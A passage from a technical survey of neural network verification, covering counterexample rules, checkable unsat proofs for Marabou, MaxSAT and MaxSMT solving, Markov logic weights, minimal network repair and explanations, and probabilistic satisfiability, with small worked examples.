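Ladner and colleagues' penalty counts combine incorrect results with missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many proofs were false. A tool that correctly returns sat but writes its counterexample badly also receives a penalty. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 94 penalties may also include both kinds of failure.

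The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions of the query within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. For example, for the small network with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the query y ≥ 1.00005 is unsat, but x = 1 misses the condition by 0.00005 and would be accepted with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

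Under the new rule, the input must meet its conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes network files. If the output also meets its conditions exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that returned unsat was wrong. If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that returned sat still receives full points, but its answer does not count against a tool that returned unsat. The tolerance is for valid counterexamples near a boundary, where the tool and the reference program may round differently. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise because the reference program also uses floating point. The rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but another version of the program might produce different ones.

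### Evidence for an unsat answer

An unsat answer can come with evidence, just as a sat answer comes with a counterexample. By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear constraints has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of the constraints is an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. The weights, called multipliers, must not be negative for inequalities but can have either sign for equations.

Take the small network with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, which the triangle relaxation refutes without a split. With the variables moved to the left, the two triangle bounds and the other constraints needed are:

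| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| v₁ᶠ − x/2 ≤ 0.5 | 1 |
| v₂ᶠ + x/2 ≤ 0.5 | 1 |
| y − v₁ᶠ − v₂ᶠ = 0 | 1 |
| −y ≤ −1.5 | 1 |

Adding them cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.5.

The multipliers are not always 1. For −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5, the triangle bounds become v₁ᶠ ≤ (x + 2)/3 and v₂ᶠ ≤ (2 − 2x)/3, and their sum still contains x. Adding the constraint −x ≤ 2 with a multiplier of 1/3 eliminates x and again leaves 0 ≤ −0.5.

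The proof can still work if the solver rounds its multipliers. If it returns 0.333 instead of 1/3, the sum becomes roughly x/3000 ≤ −0.5007, which is still impossible for x ≥ −2. The checker only has to treat the multipliers as exact fractions and test whether they produce a contradiction. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), this takes time proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

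### Proofs with case splits

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* introduced checkable proofs for Marabou in 2022. These proofs use multipliers to combine the equations into a single equation with zero on the right, and the vari
bounds must force its left-hand side to be negative. When the search splits on neurons, the proof is a tree with one set of multipliers for each leaf.

Without the triangle bounds, the query y ≥ 1.5 on [−1, 1] needs one split. With g₁ = v₁ᶠ − v₁ᵇ as before, the two leaves are:

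| Neuron 1 | Combined equation | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | v₁ᶠ + v₂ᶠ − y = 0 | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| active | x + g₁ + v₂ᶠ − y = 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

The first leaf uses the bound v₂ᶠ ≤ 1, which follows from −x ≤ 1. The second uses v₂ᶠ ≤ 0, which holds because neuron 1 is active and so x ≥ 0. Both bounds depend on the ReLU, which is not linear, so multipliers alone cannot justify them. The proof records them as lemmas, each with its own multipliers and a rule for the ReLU step.

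A checker goes through the tree, confirms that every split covers both phases, verifies the lemmas, and combines the equations at each leaf. It never divides, so its arithmetic is more stable than the solver's. If rounding has led the solver to a false unsat answer, the check fails at some leaf and the user receives a warning. The property may still be true when the check fails, but the proof does not establish it.

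Producing proofs takes a lot of computation. The tree can have exponentially many leaves, and Marabou records lemmas before it knows whether the proof will need them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that a verifier has to switch off any optimisation whose steps it cannot justify. The paper proposes proving the property for a simplified network, and then separately proving that this network covers the original's behaviour.

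Isac and colleagues (2025) shrink Marabou's proofs with the tracing procedure that PICID also uses, deleting the lemmas that no leaf depends on. In the tree above, the solver would probably also have recorded the bound v₁ᶠ ≤ 1, which can be deleted because neither leaf uses it. Across several benchmarks, their best algorithm reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and average checking time by 30% to 88%, but increased verification time by 7% to 20%. It also saves memory because it removes unused lemmas during the search.

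Work on checkable proofs is spreading beyond Marabou. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who developed NeuralSAT, have published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Ladner and colleagues cite that paper and the work on Marabou when they name a longer-term goal for the competition. The goal is to require a proof with every unsat answer, which would remove credit for lucky guesses.

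### Checking the checker

With a proof, users have to trust the checker instead of the solver. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that this is progress because a checker is relatively simple, while verifiers are usually too complex to prove correct. But Marabou's original checker was a C++ program that used floating point, so there were the same reasons to doubt it as the solver.

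Researchers therefore rewrote the proof checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a first version that lets users trade reliability for speed by choosing faster data structures over verified ones or by accepting parts of a proof unchecked. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) formally proves that the algorithm is correct, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

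### From a checked proof to a deployed network

A checked proof shows that a particular set of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints has no solution in the real numbers. Users still have to trust the program that translated the network file into these constraints, because the proof does not cover the translation.

The proof also does not cover the arithmetic of the deployed network. The small network with the extra constants 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ has a valid proof that its output is at least 0.5, yet it outputs 0 on some devices. One remedy that Jia and Rinard discuss is for the verifier to include the rounding errors of a specific implementation in its bounds, but the result no longer holds after a switch to a faster convolution algorithm or less precise hardware. They ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

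Alternatively, one can design the network so that rounding errors don't change the result. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. The exact weighted sums are then multiples of s₀s₁. If the implementation's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. The solver and the device then compute the same values, whatever the order of operations. Binarised networks are an extreme case of this design. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that there was much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

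The choice of property also remains open. The ACAS Xu property that 35 networks violated was too strict. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because the solver proves it and the checker accepts the proof with no sign of a mistake.

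## Clauses with weights: MaxSAT and MaxSMT

Every clause in the queries so far was certain, so a satisfying assignment had to satisfy all of them. Much of what people know about a system is less certain. For example, an engineer might believe that an intruding aircraft usually holds its heading. A clause expressing this belief can be uncertain in three ways, and each leads to a different calculation.

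| Meaning of the clause | What the user supplies | What the solver computes |
|---|---|---|
| It may be violated at a cost | A penalty | The cheapest assignment |
| It holds with a stated probability | A number such as 0.9 | Whether any probability distribution agrees with all the stated numbers |
| It depends on quantities with a known distribution | The distribution, here of headings | The probability that the clause holds |

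Penalties need the smallest change to a solver, because the answer is still a single assignment.

### Hard and soft clauses

Weighted partial MaxSAT is the optimisation version of Boolean satisfiability. Alòs, Ansótegui and Torres (2026), in *Revisiting SAT-Based Solvers*, define an instance as a collection of clauses, each with a weight that is a natural number or infinity. A clause of infinite weight is hard and must hold. The other clauses are soft, and violating one costs its weight. The task is to satisfy every hard clause while keeping the total weight of the violated soft clauses as low as possible. (These clause weights have nothing to do with the weights inside a neural network.)

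Take the hard clause A ∨ B and two soft clauses, ¬A with weight 3 and ¬B with weight 2.

| A | B | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | Not allowed |
| false | true | 2 |
| true | false | 3 |
| true | true | 5 |

The optimum makes B true and A false, at a cost of 2.

### Core-guided search

A table of all truth assignments to n atoms has 2ⁿ rows, so solvers need a way to avoid writing it out. Core-guided solvers start by requiring every soft clause to hold, then relax that requirement as little as possible.

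1. Ask a SAT solver whether all the hard and soft clauses can hold together. If they can, the cost paid so far is the optimum.
2. If they cannot, the SAT solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which here means a set of soft clauses that cannot all hold given the hard ones.
3. Every permitted assignment violates at least one clause in the core, so pay the smallest weight w in it. Subtract w from the weight of each clause in the core.
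4. Relax the core by adding new soft clauses of weight w that charge for any violation beyond the first. Return to step 1.

In the example, the core is {¬A, ¬B} and its smallest weight is 2. Subtracting 2 from each weight removes ¬B and leaves ¬A with weight 1. The new soft clause, ¬A ∨ ¬B, has weight 2 and is false only when A and B are both true. The SAT solver can now satisfy all the remaining clauses by making A false and B true, so the optimum is 2.

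The relaxation leaves the total penalty of every assignment unchanged. If A and B are both true, the 2 already counted, 1 for ¬A and 2 for the new clause still add up to 5. The resolution step used in clause learning doesn't always preserve the total. An assignment can violate x ∨ p or ¬x ∨ q and still satisfy the resulting clause p ∨ q, so replacing the first two clauses with p ∨ q would lose a penalty. The SAT solver can use resolution to find the core, but the optimiser needs a rule that preserves the total penalty to rewrite it.

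For a core of n clauses, step 4 adds n − 1 constraints. The first allows at most one clause to be violated, the second at most two, and so on. Many current solvers relax cores this way, following a 2012 algorithm called OLL. The older method of Zhaohui Fu and Sharad Malik adds an extra atom to each clause in the core, so that the clause need not hold if its atom is true, and lets at most one of these atoms be true. *Unsatisfiable Cores for Constraint Programming* (2013) describes a weighted version of this method.

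Alòs and colleagues prove that the order in which a solver finds cores can make the resulting SAT problems exponentially harder. Pan, Wang and Cai (2025), in *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT*, start with the heaviest clauses and add lighter ones later. They also shrink each core by dropping clauses that are not needed for the contradiction. Their solver, CASHWMaxSAT, solved 438 of the 571 weighted problems from the 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation, with a limit of one hour each. Without these two techniques it solved 417, and the best competing stand-alone solver solved 425.

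Another approach, the implicit hitting set method, keeps all the cores it has found. It picks the set of soft clauses with the lowest total weight that includes at least one from every core, drops those clauses, and checks whether the rest can be satisfied together. If they cannot, the SAT solver returns another core. The best-known solver of this kind, MaxHS, solved 443 of the same 571 problems using a commercial optimiser. Justus, Berg and colleagues (2026) report that nobody has maintained it since 2022, and that its reliance on proprietary software keeps it out of the annual evaluation. No method is best on every kind of problem. Bonacina, Levy and Liberal (2026) found that the ranking of their new algorithms and OLL depended on the structure of the problems.

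### Arithmetic in the clauses

MaxSMT allows clauses to contain atoms from a theory, such as linear inequalities. For example, a hard clause can require the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, to output at least 0.5. To favor values of x near zero, we can add the soft clauses x ≤ 0.2 with weight 3 and x ≥ −0.2 with weight 2.

The two soft clauses are compatible with each other, but the theory solver finds that they cannot both hold alongside the hard clauses, because an output of 0.5 requires x ≥ 0.5 or x ≤ −0.5. This is the same core as in the Boolean example, with A standing for x > 0.2 and B for x < −0.2. The solver violates the soft clause with the lower weight, which is 2, and returns an input such as x = −0.5.

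Optimization modulo theories extends this to minimising or maximising any numerical objective. *On Optimization Modulo Theories, MaxSMT and Sorting Networks* (2017) describes the usual method, in which the solver finds a satisfying truth assignment, optimises the objective within it, then requires a strictly better value and searches again. To find the largest output of the small network for −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, the solver might first try neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. Then y = x, which is at most 0.5, so the solver adds y > 0.5. The opposite phases give y = −x, with a maximum of 1. Adding y > 1 makes the formula unsatisfiable, so 1 is the exact maximum. An ordinary verification query would show only whether the output could reach one chosen threshold.

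MaxSMT is a special case of optimisation modulo theories. Each soft clause c is replaced by the hard clause c ∨ b, where b is a new atom, and the solver minimises the total weight of the b's that are true. According to *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs* (2014), Robert Nieuwenhuis and Albert Oliveras introduced optimisation into SMT in a 2006 paper that treated each improved bound as a strengthening of the theory.

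*Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (Cen, Ebler and Fong, 2026) replaces the search over truth values with gradient descent. It turns each constraint into a function that equals −1 when the constraint holds and 1 when it does not. The solver, FourierSMT, lets Boolean variables take values between −1 and 1. It also smooths the inequalities with random noise so that they have useful gradients, and reduces the noise as it descends. On a GPU, FourierSMT solved 20 scheduling and 10 chip-placement problems that none of seven other SMT solvers, running on CPUs, finished within 1,000 seconds.

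FourierSMT also weights its clauses, but only to guide the search. Every clause is hard, and the solver raises the weight of any that stays violated. It returns "sat" or "unknown", so on a verification query it could find a counterexample but not prove that a property holds. Cen and colleagues did not test it on neural networks.

### Weights as log-odds

A penalty of 3 has no obvious meaning outside the optimisation. Markov logic supplies one by turning costs into probabilities. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, make the probability of an assignment proportional to exp(s), where s is the total weight of the soft formulas it satisfies. Since satisfied and violated weights always add up to the same total, this is the same as

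P(assignment) ∝ exp(−cost),

with probability zero for any assignment that violates a hard clause. In the example, the three permitted assignments receive:

| Assignment | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 2 | 0.1353 | 0.705 |
| A only | 3 | 0.0498 | 0.259 |
| Both | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.035 |

The clause ¬A holds only in the first row, so its probability is about 0.705. If it were the only clause, its weight of 3 would give it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.953. The difference is larger for ¬B, whose probability falls from 0.881 to 0.259, so a clause with a positive weight can be more likely false than true.

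Richardson and Domingos explain that a weight is the log-odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, other things being equal. With B true, making A false multiplies the probability by e³, or about 20, because the weight is 3. With B false, the hard clause means that A must be true. Formulas that share atoms interfere in this way even when none of them is hard.

So a weight is not the probability of its clause. Treating it as one can even produce inconsistent probabilities: ¬A and ¬B can never hold together, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but 0.953 and 0.881 do. Scaling the weights from 3 and 2 to 30 and 20 keeps the same optimum but raises the probability of ¬A to 0.99995. Penalties chosen only to rank solutions therefore do not specify probabilities.

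Richardson and Domingos recommend obtaining particular probabilities by writing down a target for every formula and fitting all the weights together. This assumes that the targets are compatible, and probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether they are.

Weights are useful partly because they allow soft clauses to contradict one another. Four volunteers wrote 96 formulas about a university department for Richardson and Domingos, and the collection was inconsistent. An inconsistent collection implies every statement in pure logic, but Markov logic still assigns sensible probabilities.

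Under this reading, a MaxSAT solver finds the most probable assignment. That assignment may not be representative, since many others can be nearly as probable. *Extending CDCL-based Model Enumeration with Weights* (Spallitta and Vardi, 2026) presents a clause-learning solver that lists the k assignments of greatest weight, or all those above a threshold. Each literal has a positive weight, and the weight of an assignment is the product of its literals' weights. The solver multiplies the weights of the literals assigned so far by the largest available weight of each unassigned atom. If the product falls below the threshold, the solver treats this as a conflict and learns a clause.

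In one example, the larger weights for three atoms are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.2. Making the third atom false has weight 0.3, so the largest possible product is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144. This is below the threshold, so the solver learns that the third atom must be true.

In tests that asked for the 50 best assignments, the better version of this solver was the fastest of four on 380 of 389 problems derived from Bayesian networks. It did worse on 39 problems from a MaxSAT competition, solving 21 while MaxHS solved 31. Spallitta and Vardi attribute this to many assignments having nearly the same weight, so that a threshold excludes few of them. Their method handles only Boolean formulas so far, though they argue that it would extend naturally to SMT.

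### The smallest repair of a network

Retraining a network to fix a property violation may also change behaviour that was fine. In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) instead look for the smallest change to the network's weights that corrects its outputs on a given list of inputs. The inputs are fixed and the weights are the unknowns, the reverse of the usual verification problem.

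If several layers may change, the unknowns multiply one another and the constraints become nonlinear. Goldberger and colleagues therefore change only one layer. For a fixed input, the values entering that layer are constants, so the changes act like the inputs of a new, shorter ReLU network. An ordinary verifier can determine whether changes of at most δ suffice, and binary search finds the smallest δ. If only the output layer may change and δ bounds the largest change to any single weight, one linear program is enough to find it.

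For the small network, suppose the output at x = 2 should be at most 1.5. The hidden neurons have the values 2 and 0, so the output is twice the first output weight. Lowering that weight from 1 to 0.75 is the smallest repair. It also lowers the output for every other positive input. For example, f(1) is now 0.75.

Goldberger and colleagues put the method in a loop, because correcting a list of points does not establish a property over a whole region. A verifier checks the repaired network, and any new counterexample joins the list for the next repair. If a repaired network passes, the repair is the smallest possible for that layer, because any change that establishes the property must also correct every point on the list. They tried the loop on an ACAS Xu network that sometimes advised a strong turn where it should not, but stopped it after several days, while it was still checking the third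 repair.

The argument for small repairs is that they are less likely to disturb other behaviour. The evidence in the same paper is mixed, and it shows that minimising changes to the weights does not guarantee that behaviour changes as little as possible. One experiment used a digit classifier with 97% accuracy and 100 "watermarks", inputs deliberately given odd labels so that the owner can recognise a copy. Removing one watermark while minimising the largest change to any weight reduced accuracy to about 87%. Minimising the sum of all changes instead gave 94% on average, but 56% in the worst case.

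Earlier researchers repaired networks by solving a sequence of MaxSMT problems, but did not guarantee that the changes were minimal. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the verification-based approach to several layers.

### The smallest explanation of a prediction

As in the traffic-sign experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues, an explanation is a set of input features that guarantees the label when fixed. Checking one set takes one verification query. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) distinguishes between a minimal explanation, from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and a minimum explanation, which has the fewest features possible.

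Suppose a network labels an input "far" if |x₁| + |x₂| + 2|x₃| ≥ 2, with every feature between −1 and 1, and take the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing x₃ alone guarantees the label. Fixing x₁ and x₂ together also guarantees it, but releasing either one loses the guarantee. Both sets are therefore minimal, but only {x₃} has the minimum size. A verifier that releases one feature at a time and starts with x₃ will end with {x₁, x₂}.

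Finding a minimum explanation is a MaxSAT problem whose hard clauses arrive during the search. Each feature has a soft clause saying that it is free. Whenever the verifier finds a counterexample, at least one of the features that it changed must be fixed, which gives a new hard clause. The search might run as follows:

| Fixed features | Counterexample | New hard clause |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | Fix x₁, x₂ or x₃ |
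| x₁ | (1, 0, 0) | Fix x₂ or x₃ |
| x₂ | (0, 1, 0) | Fix x₁ or x₃ |
| x₃ | None | – |

This is the hitting set method, with counterexamples in place of cores. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) uses it for machine-learning models generally, and notes that finding a smallest explanation is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class above NP. This is plausible, since even checking a candidate takes a full verification query.

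Unequal weights penalize fixing some features more than others. If fixing x₃ has weight 3 and fixing each of the others has weight 1, the optimum becomes {x₁, x₂}. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) applies such weights to language classifiers, with Marabou and another verifier, Neurify, as the checkers. If the minimum-weight explanation still includes features with a prohibitively large weight, every explanation must include at least one such feature. Assigning such weights to words that should be irrelevant therefore tests whether a prediction depends on them.

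### Planning with binarised networks

Because binarised networks translate into Boolean clauses, a MaxSAT solver can optimise over them directly. *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (2018) applies this approach to planning, using a binarised network that has learned how actions change the state of an environment. The hard clauses encode the network, tie its input and output to the states before and after each action, fix the starting state, and require the goal to hold at the end. The soft clauses define which plan is best.

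These problems served as benchmarks in the MaxSAT Evaluation 2021. The networks are tiny. *Planning with Learned Binarized Neural Networks Benchmarks for MaxSAT Evaluation 2021* (2021) lists one for grid navigation with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 96 neurons and 16 outputs. But the formula repeats the network's constraints for every step of the plan. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the neurons' counting constraints as the main reason the clause encodings grow so large. Solvers that handle such constraints without translating them into clauses can reason about binarised networks with thousands of neurons.

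## Clauses with probabilities: probabilistic satisfiability

Probabilistic satisfiability (PSAT) gives each formula in a list a probability of being true, rather than a penalty that only ranks truth assignments. The problem is to decide whether some probability distribution over truth assignments gives every formula its stated probability. If all the probabilities are 1, this is ordinary satisfiability.

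In 1854, George Boole posed the general problem of finding the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019), several people independently rediscovered the problem before Nils Nilsson introduced it to computer science in 1986. Nilsson wrote it as a system of linear constraints with one unknown for each truth assignment, and most solvers still start from this system.

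### The linear program

Take P(A) = 0.7 and P(A ⇒ B) = 0.8, where A ⇒ B is the clause ¬A ∨ B. Two atoms have four truth assignments, each with an unknown probability:

| A | B | A ⇒ B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | π₁ |
| true | false | false | π₂ |
| false | true | true | π₃ |
| false | false | true | π₄ |

None of the four can be negative, and they must satisfy three equations:

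```
π₁ + π₂ + π₃ + π₄ = 1
π₁ + π₂           = 0.7
π₁      + π₃ + π₄ = 0.8
```

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives π₂ = 0.2, so π₁ = 0.5. The equations do not determine how the remaining 0.3 divides between π₃ and π₄. Since B is true in the first and third rows, P(B) = 0.5 + π₃, which can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. If the user also states P(B) = 0.3, π₃ would have to be −0.2, so the answer is unsat.

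The same steps work for any two starting values and give

P(A) + P(A ⇒ B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A ⇒ B).

If P(A) and P(A ⇒ B) are both 1, B is certain, as in modus ponens. Nilsson called the search for bounds on P(B) probabilistic entailment. A linear programming solver finds them by minimising and then maximising P(B) under the same constraints.

The answer is an interval because the stated probabilities do not determine how A and B depend on each other. Finger and De Bona, in *A Logic Based Algorithm for Solving Probabilistic Satisfiability*, emphasize that PSAT does not assume statistical independence, which suits systems whose parts interact in unknown ways. If A and B were independent, then 0.7 × (1 − P(B)) would equal 0.2, and the interval would narrow to a single value, P(B) = 5/7, or about 0.714. Without that assumption, the interval may be too wide to be useful.

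Finger also explains the problem in terms of betting, following Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a bookmaker uses the stated probabilities as prices for tickets that pay 1 if a formula is true, and lets customers buy or sell at those prices. If P(B) = 0.3 is one of the stated probabilities, a customer can sell a ticket on A for 0.7 and one on A ⇒ B for 0.8, and buy one on B for 0.3, which leaves the customer with 1.2. In all four rows of the table, the customer then owes at most 1 after cashing the ticket on B, so the bookmaker loses at least 0.2. De Finetti proved that a customer can guarantee a profit in this way exactly when the PSAT instance is unsatisfiable.

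The customer's bets are also a checkable proof of unsatisfiability, like the multipliers in Farkas' lemma. Adding the equations for A and A ⇒ B and subtracting the one for B gives π₁ + π₂ + π₄ = 1.2, which is impossible for probabilities that add up to 1.

### Why a few truth assignments are enough

With n atoms there are 2ⁿ unknowns, so a full list of their values is too long to be an NP certificate. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) point out in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that a short list always suffices.

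An instance with m formulas has m + 1 equations, including the one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a solution gives positive probability to more than m + 1 truth assignments. Their columns of coefficients are linearly dependent, so one can shift probability among these assignments, keeping every equation satisfied, until one of them reaches zero. Repeating this step leaves at most m + 1 assignments with positive probability, which is called a basic solution in linear programming. The certificate lists these assignments and their probabilities, which are fractions of polynomial length. PSAT is therefore in NP, and it is NP-complete because it includes ordinary satisfiability as a special case.

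Georgakopoulos and colleagues also proved that PSAT stays NP-complete when every clause has at most two literals. Ordinary satisfiability takes polynomial time for such clauses, so the probabilities must add some difficulty. The proof reduces graph three-colouring, in which neighbouring vertices must have different colours, to this restricted form of PSAT. Each vertex u has three atoms, u₁, u₂ and u₃, one for each colour. Two-literal clauses with probability 1 rule out giving a vertex two colours or giving two neighbours the same colour.

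These clauses alone would allow a vertex to have no colour. Normally the three-literal clause u₁ ∨ u₂ ∨ u₃ would rule that out, but here the probabilities do. Each of the three atoms has probability 1/3, and no two can be true together, so one of them is true with probability 1. Every truth assignment with positive probability is therefore a legal colouring. Conversely, rotating the colours of one legal colouring gives two more, and a distribution with probability 1/3 on each of the three satisfies the instance.

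Conditional probabilities can also be written as linear equations. P(B | A) = 0.9 becomes P(A ∧ B) − 0.9·P(A) = 0, provided that P(A) is not zero. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that checking a list of conditional probabilities is also NP-complete. Finger reports that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete, if a single constraint can combine probabilities with different conditions.

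### Column generation

Since a solution needs only a few truth assignments, a solver can start with a few and look for others as required. This method is called column generation because each truth assignment is a column of the linear program.

Probabilistic satisfiability solvers work best when the instance separates the certain formulas from the uncertain ones. Finger and De Bona use a normal form with a set of hard clauses and a list of k atoms with stated probabilities. Any instance can take this form. For example, one can replace P(A ⇒ B) = 0.8 with P(C) = 0.8, where C is a new atom, and add a hard formula that makes C equivalent to A ⇒ B. The linear program then has only k + 1 equations, however many hard clauses there are.

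Finger describes the procedure as follows.

1. Begin with k + 1 truth assignments that can match the stated probabilities, ignoring the hard clauses. Some of these assignments may be forbidden.
2. Solve the linear program that gives the forbidden assignments as little total probability as possible. If the minimum is 0, answer sat.
3. Otherwise, read off the dual prices, one for each equation. A price measures how fast the minimum would change if the number on the right of that equation changed.
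4. Search for a permitted assignment with a positive total price, counting the price of the first equation and of every atom that the assignment makes true. Adding such an assignment can lower the minimum, so add it and return to step 2. If none exists, answer unsat.

One of Finger's examples concerns a disease. A doctor's hypothesis is that every patient has at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60% of patients. The hard clauses are g₁ ∨ g₂, g₁ ∨ g₃ and g₂ ∨ g₃, and the stated probabilities are P(g₁) = P(g₂) = P(g₃) = 0.6. Starting from four suitable assignments, the search takes two rounds:

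| Round | Gene sets in the program | Least forbidden probability | Prices (total; g₁, g₂, g₃) | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} | 0.4 | 1; −1, 0, 0 | {2,3} |
| 2 | the same and {2,3} | 0.1 | 1; −½, −½, −½ | – |

In the first round, the program can only assign probability 0.6 to patients with all three genes and 0.4 to patients with none. The prices favour a permitted set without gene 1, and {2,3} is the only one. In the second round, the program assigns 0.3 to each pair and 0.1 to patients with none. A set with a positive total price would now need fewer than two genes, which the hard clauses forbid, so the answer is unsat. The minimum of 0.1 means that, if the studies are right, at least 10% of patients contradict the hypothesis.

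The search in step 4 is a weighted MaxSAT problem. In the second round, the soft clauses are ¬g₁, ¬g₂ and ¬g₃, each with weight ½. Every permitted assignment violates at least two of them, with a combined weight of at least 1, which cancels the price of 1 from the first equation. Any assignment with a positive total will do, so the solver does not have to find the best one. Finger therefore translates the condition "the total price is at least 0" into clauses, adds them to the hard clauses and calls an ordinary SAT solver.

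In 1988, Georgakopoulos and colleagues used the ellipsoid method, a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, to reduce PSAT with m clauses to about m² log m weighted MaxSAT problems on the same clauses. PSAT is therefore easy for any class of clauses for which MaxSAT is easy, such as sets of two-literal clauses in which the links between atoms form a tree. The column generation above has no such bound on the number of rounds, which Finger notes could in principle grow like 2ᵏ.

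Column generation also requires all the probability statements to hold together. *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (2015) allows them to be combined with "or" and "not". In one of its examples, exactly two of three friends will be at a certain bar tonight, and the stated probabilities are 6/7 for Alice, 5/7 for Bob and 4/7 for Charlie. These are inconsistent because they add up to 15/7 instead of 2, the number of friends present. Now suppose each number is the probability that a friend goes to their favourite of two bars, without saying which bar that is. The statements are then consistent only if Alice and Bob prefer this bar and Charlie prefers the other, which gives 6/7 + 5/7 + 3/7 = 2. The paper solves such problems with a mixed integer program of polynomial size, which represents the "or" as a choice between whole numbers.

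### Reduction to SAT and phase transitions

Because PSAT is in NP, it can be translated into a single Boolean formula in polynomial time. Finger and De Bona constructed such a translation in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2011). The formula encodes the certificate with one Boolean variable for each entry of the k + 1 chosen columns and one for each binary digit of their probabilities. Multiplying a probability by 0 or 1 becomes an "and", and addition becomes a chain of clauses with carry digits. A bound on determinants implies that each probability needs at most on the order of k log k binary digits. The formula has on the order of k³ log k variables and as many clauses.

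They used this translation to look for a phase transition. In random 3-SAT problems, nearly all formulas are satisfiable when there are fewer than 3 clauses per variable, and nearly all are unsatisfiable above 6. The switch occurs at about 4.3, where solvers also take longest. Finger and De Bona added stated probabilities to random formulas of this kind and compared two solvers:

| | Translation to SAT | Column generation with SAT |
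|---|---|---|
| Variables | 40 | 150 |
| Stated probabilities | 4 | 12 |
| Instances per ratio | 100 | 200 |
| Clauses per variable at the transition | about 4 | about 3.9 |

Both transitions lie below 4.3, as expected, because the stated probabilities further constrain the same formulas. The translation was impractical beyond very small sizes. Even six stated probabilities were almost too many near the transition. A conventional linear programming method with an equation for every hard clause was also much slower on the small instances and showed no phase transition, so whether a transition is visible depends partly on the algorithm.

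The column generation solver could handle larger problems. It solved a satisfiable instance with 400 variables, 400 clauses and 50 stated probabilities in 0.76 seconds, and an unsatisfiable one with 200 variables, 800 clauses and 100 stated probabilities in 29.4 seconds. Finger and De Bona picked both from the easy ranges on either side of the transition, so these times are a poor guide to the solver's speed on hard instances. For comparison, they cite solvers from 1990 and 1991 that handled 140 variables and 300 sentences.

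### Probabilities for arithmetic atoms

Georgakopoulos and colleagues, and Finger and De Bona, work with propositional atoms, whereas the atoms in a verification query are inequalities. The extension to inequalities is derived from the definitions. The linear program keeps its form but includes only the truth assignments that the theory allows.

Take the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and suppose that

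P(x ≥ 0.5) = 0.3 and P(x ≤ −0.5) = 0.2.

The question is how often the output is at least 0.5. Three atoms have eight truth assignments. The two conditions on x exclude each other, and y ≥ 0.5 holds exactly when one of them does, so only three assignments remain:

| x ≥ 0.5 | x ≤ −0.5 | y ≥ 0.5 | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | x = 0.7 | 0.3 |
| false | true | true | x = −0.7 | 0.2 |
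| false | false | false | x = 0 | 0.5 |

The stated probabilities determine the first two rows, and the third has the remaining probability, so P(y ≥ 0.5) is 0.5. If the atoms were unrelated, all eight assignments would be possible and P(y ≥ 0.5) could be anything from 0 to 1.

Such information usually gives a range for a probability, not a single number. For example, the same information gives only 0 ≤ P(y ≥ 1) ≤ 0.5, because the inputs with magnitude above 0.5 might all have magnitudes between 0.5 and 1, or all above 1.

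Relaxing the network gives a wider interval that still contains the true probability, because a relaxation only adds truth assignments. Suppose we also know that x lies in [−1, 1], and we replace each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. The relaxed network allows any y between |x| and 1, which adds a fourth assignment where x is between −0.5 and 0.5 but y is at least 0.5. The interval for P(y ≥ 0.5) becomes [0.5, 1].

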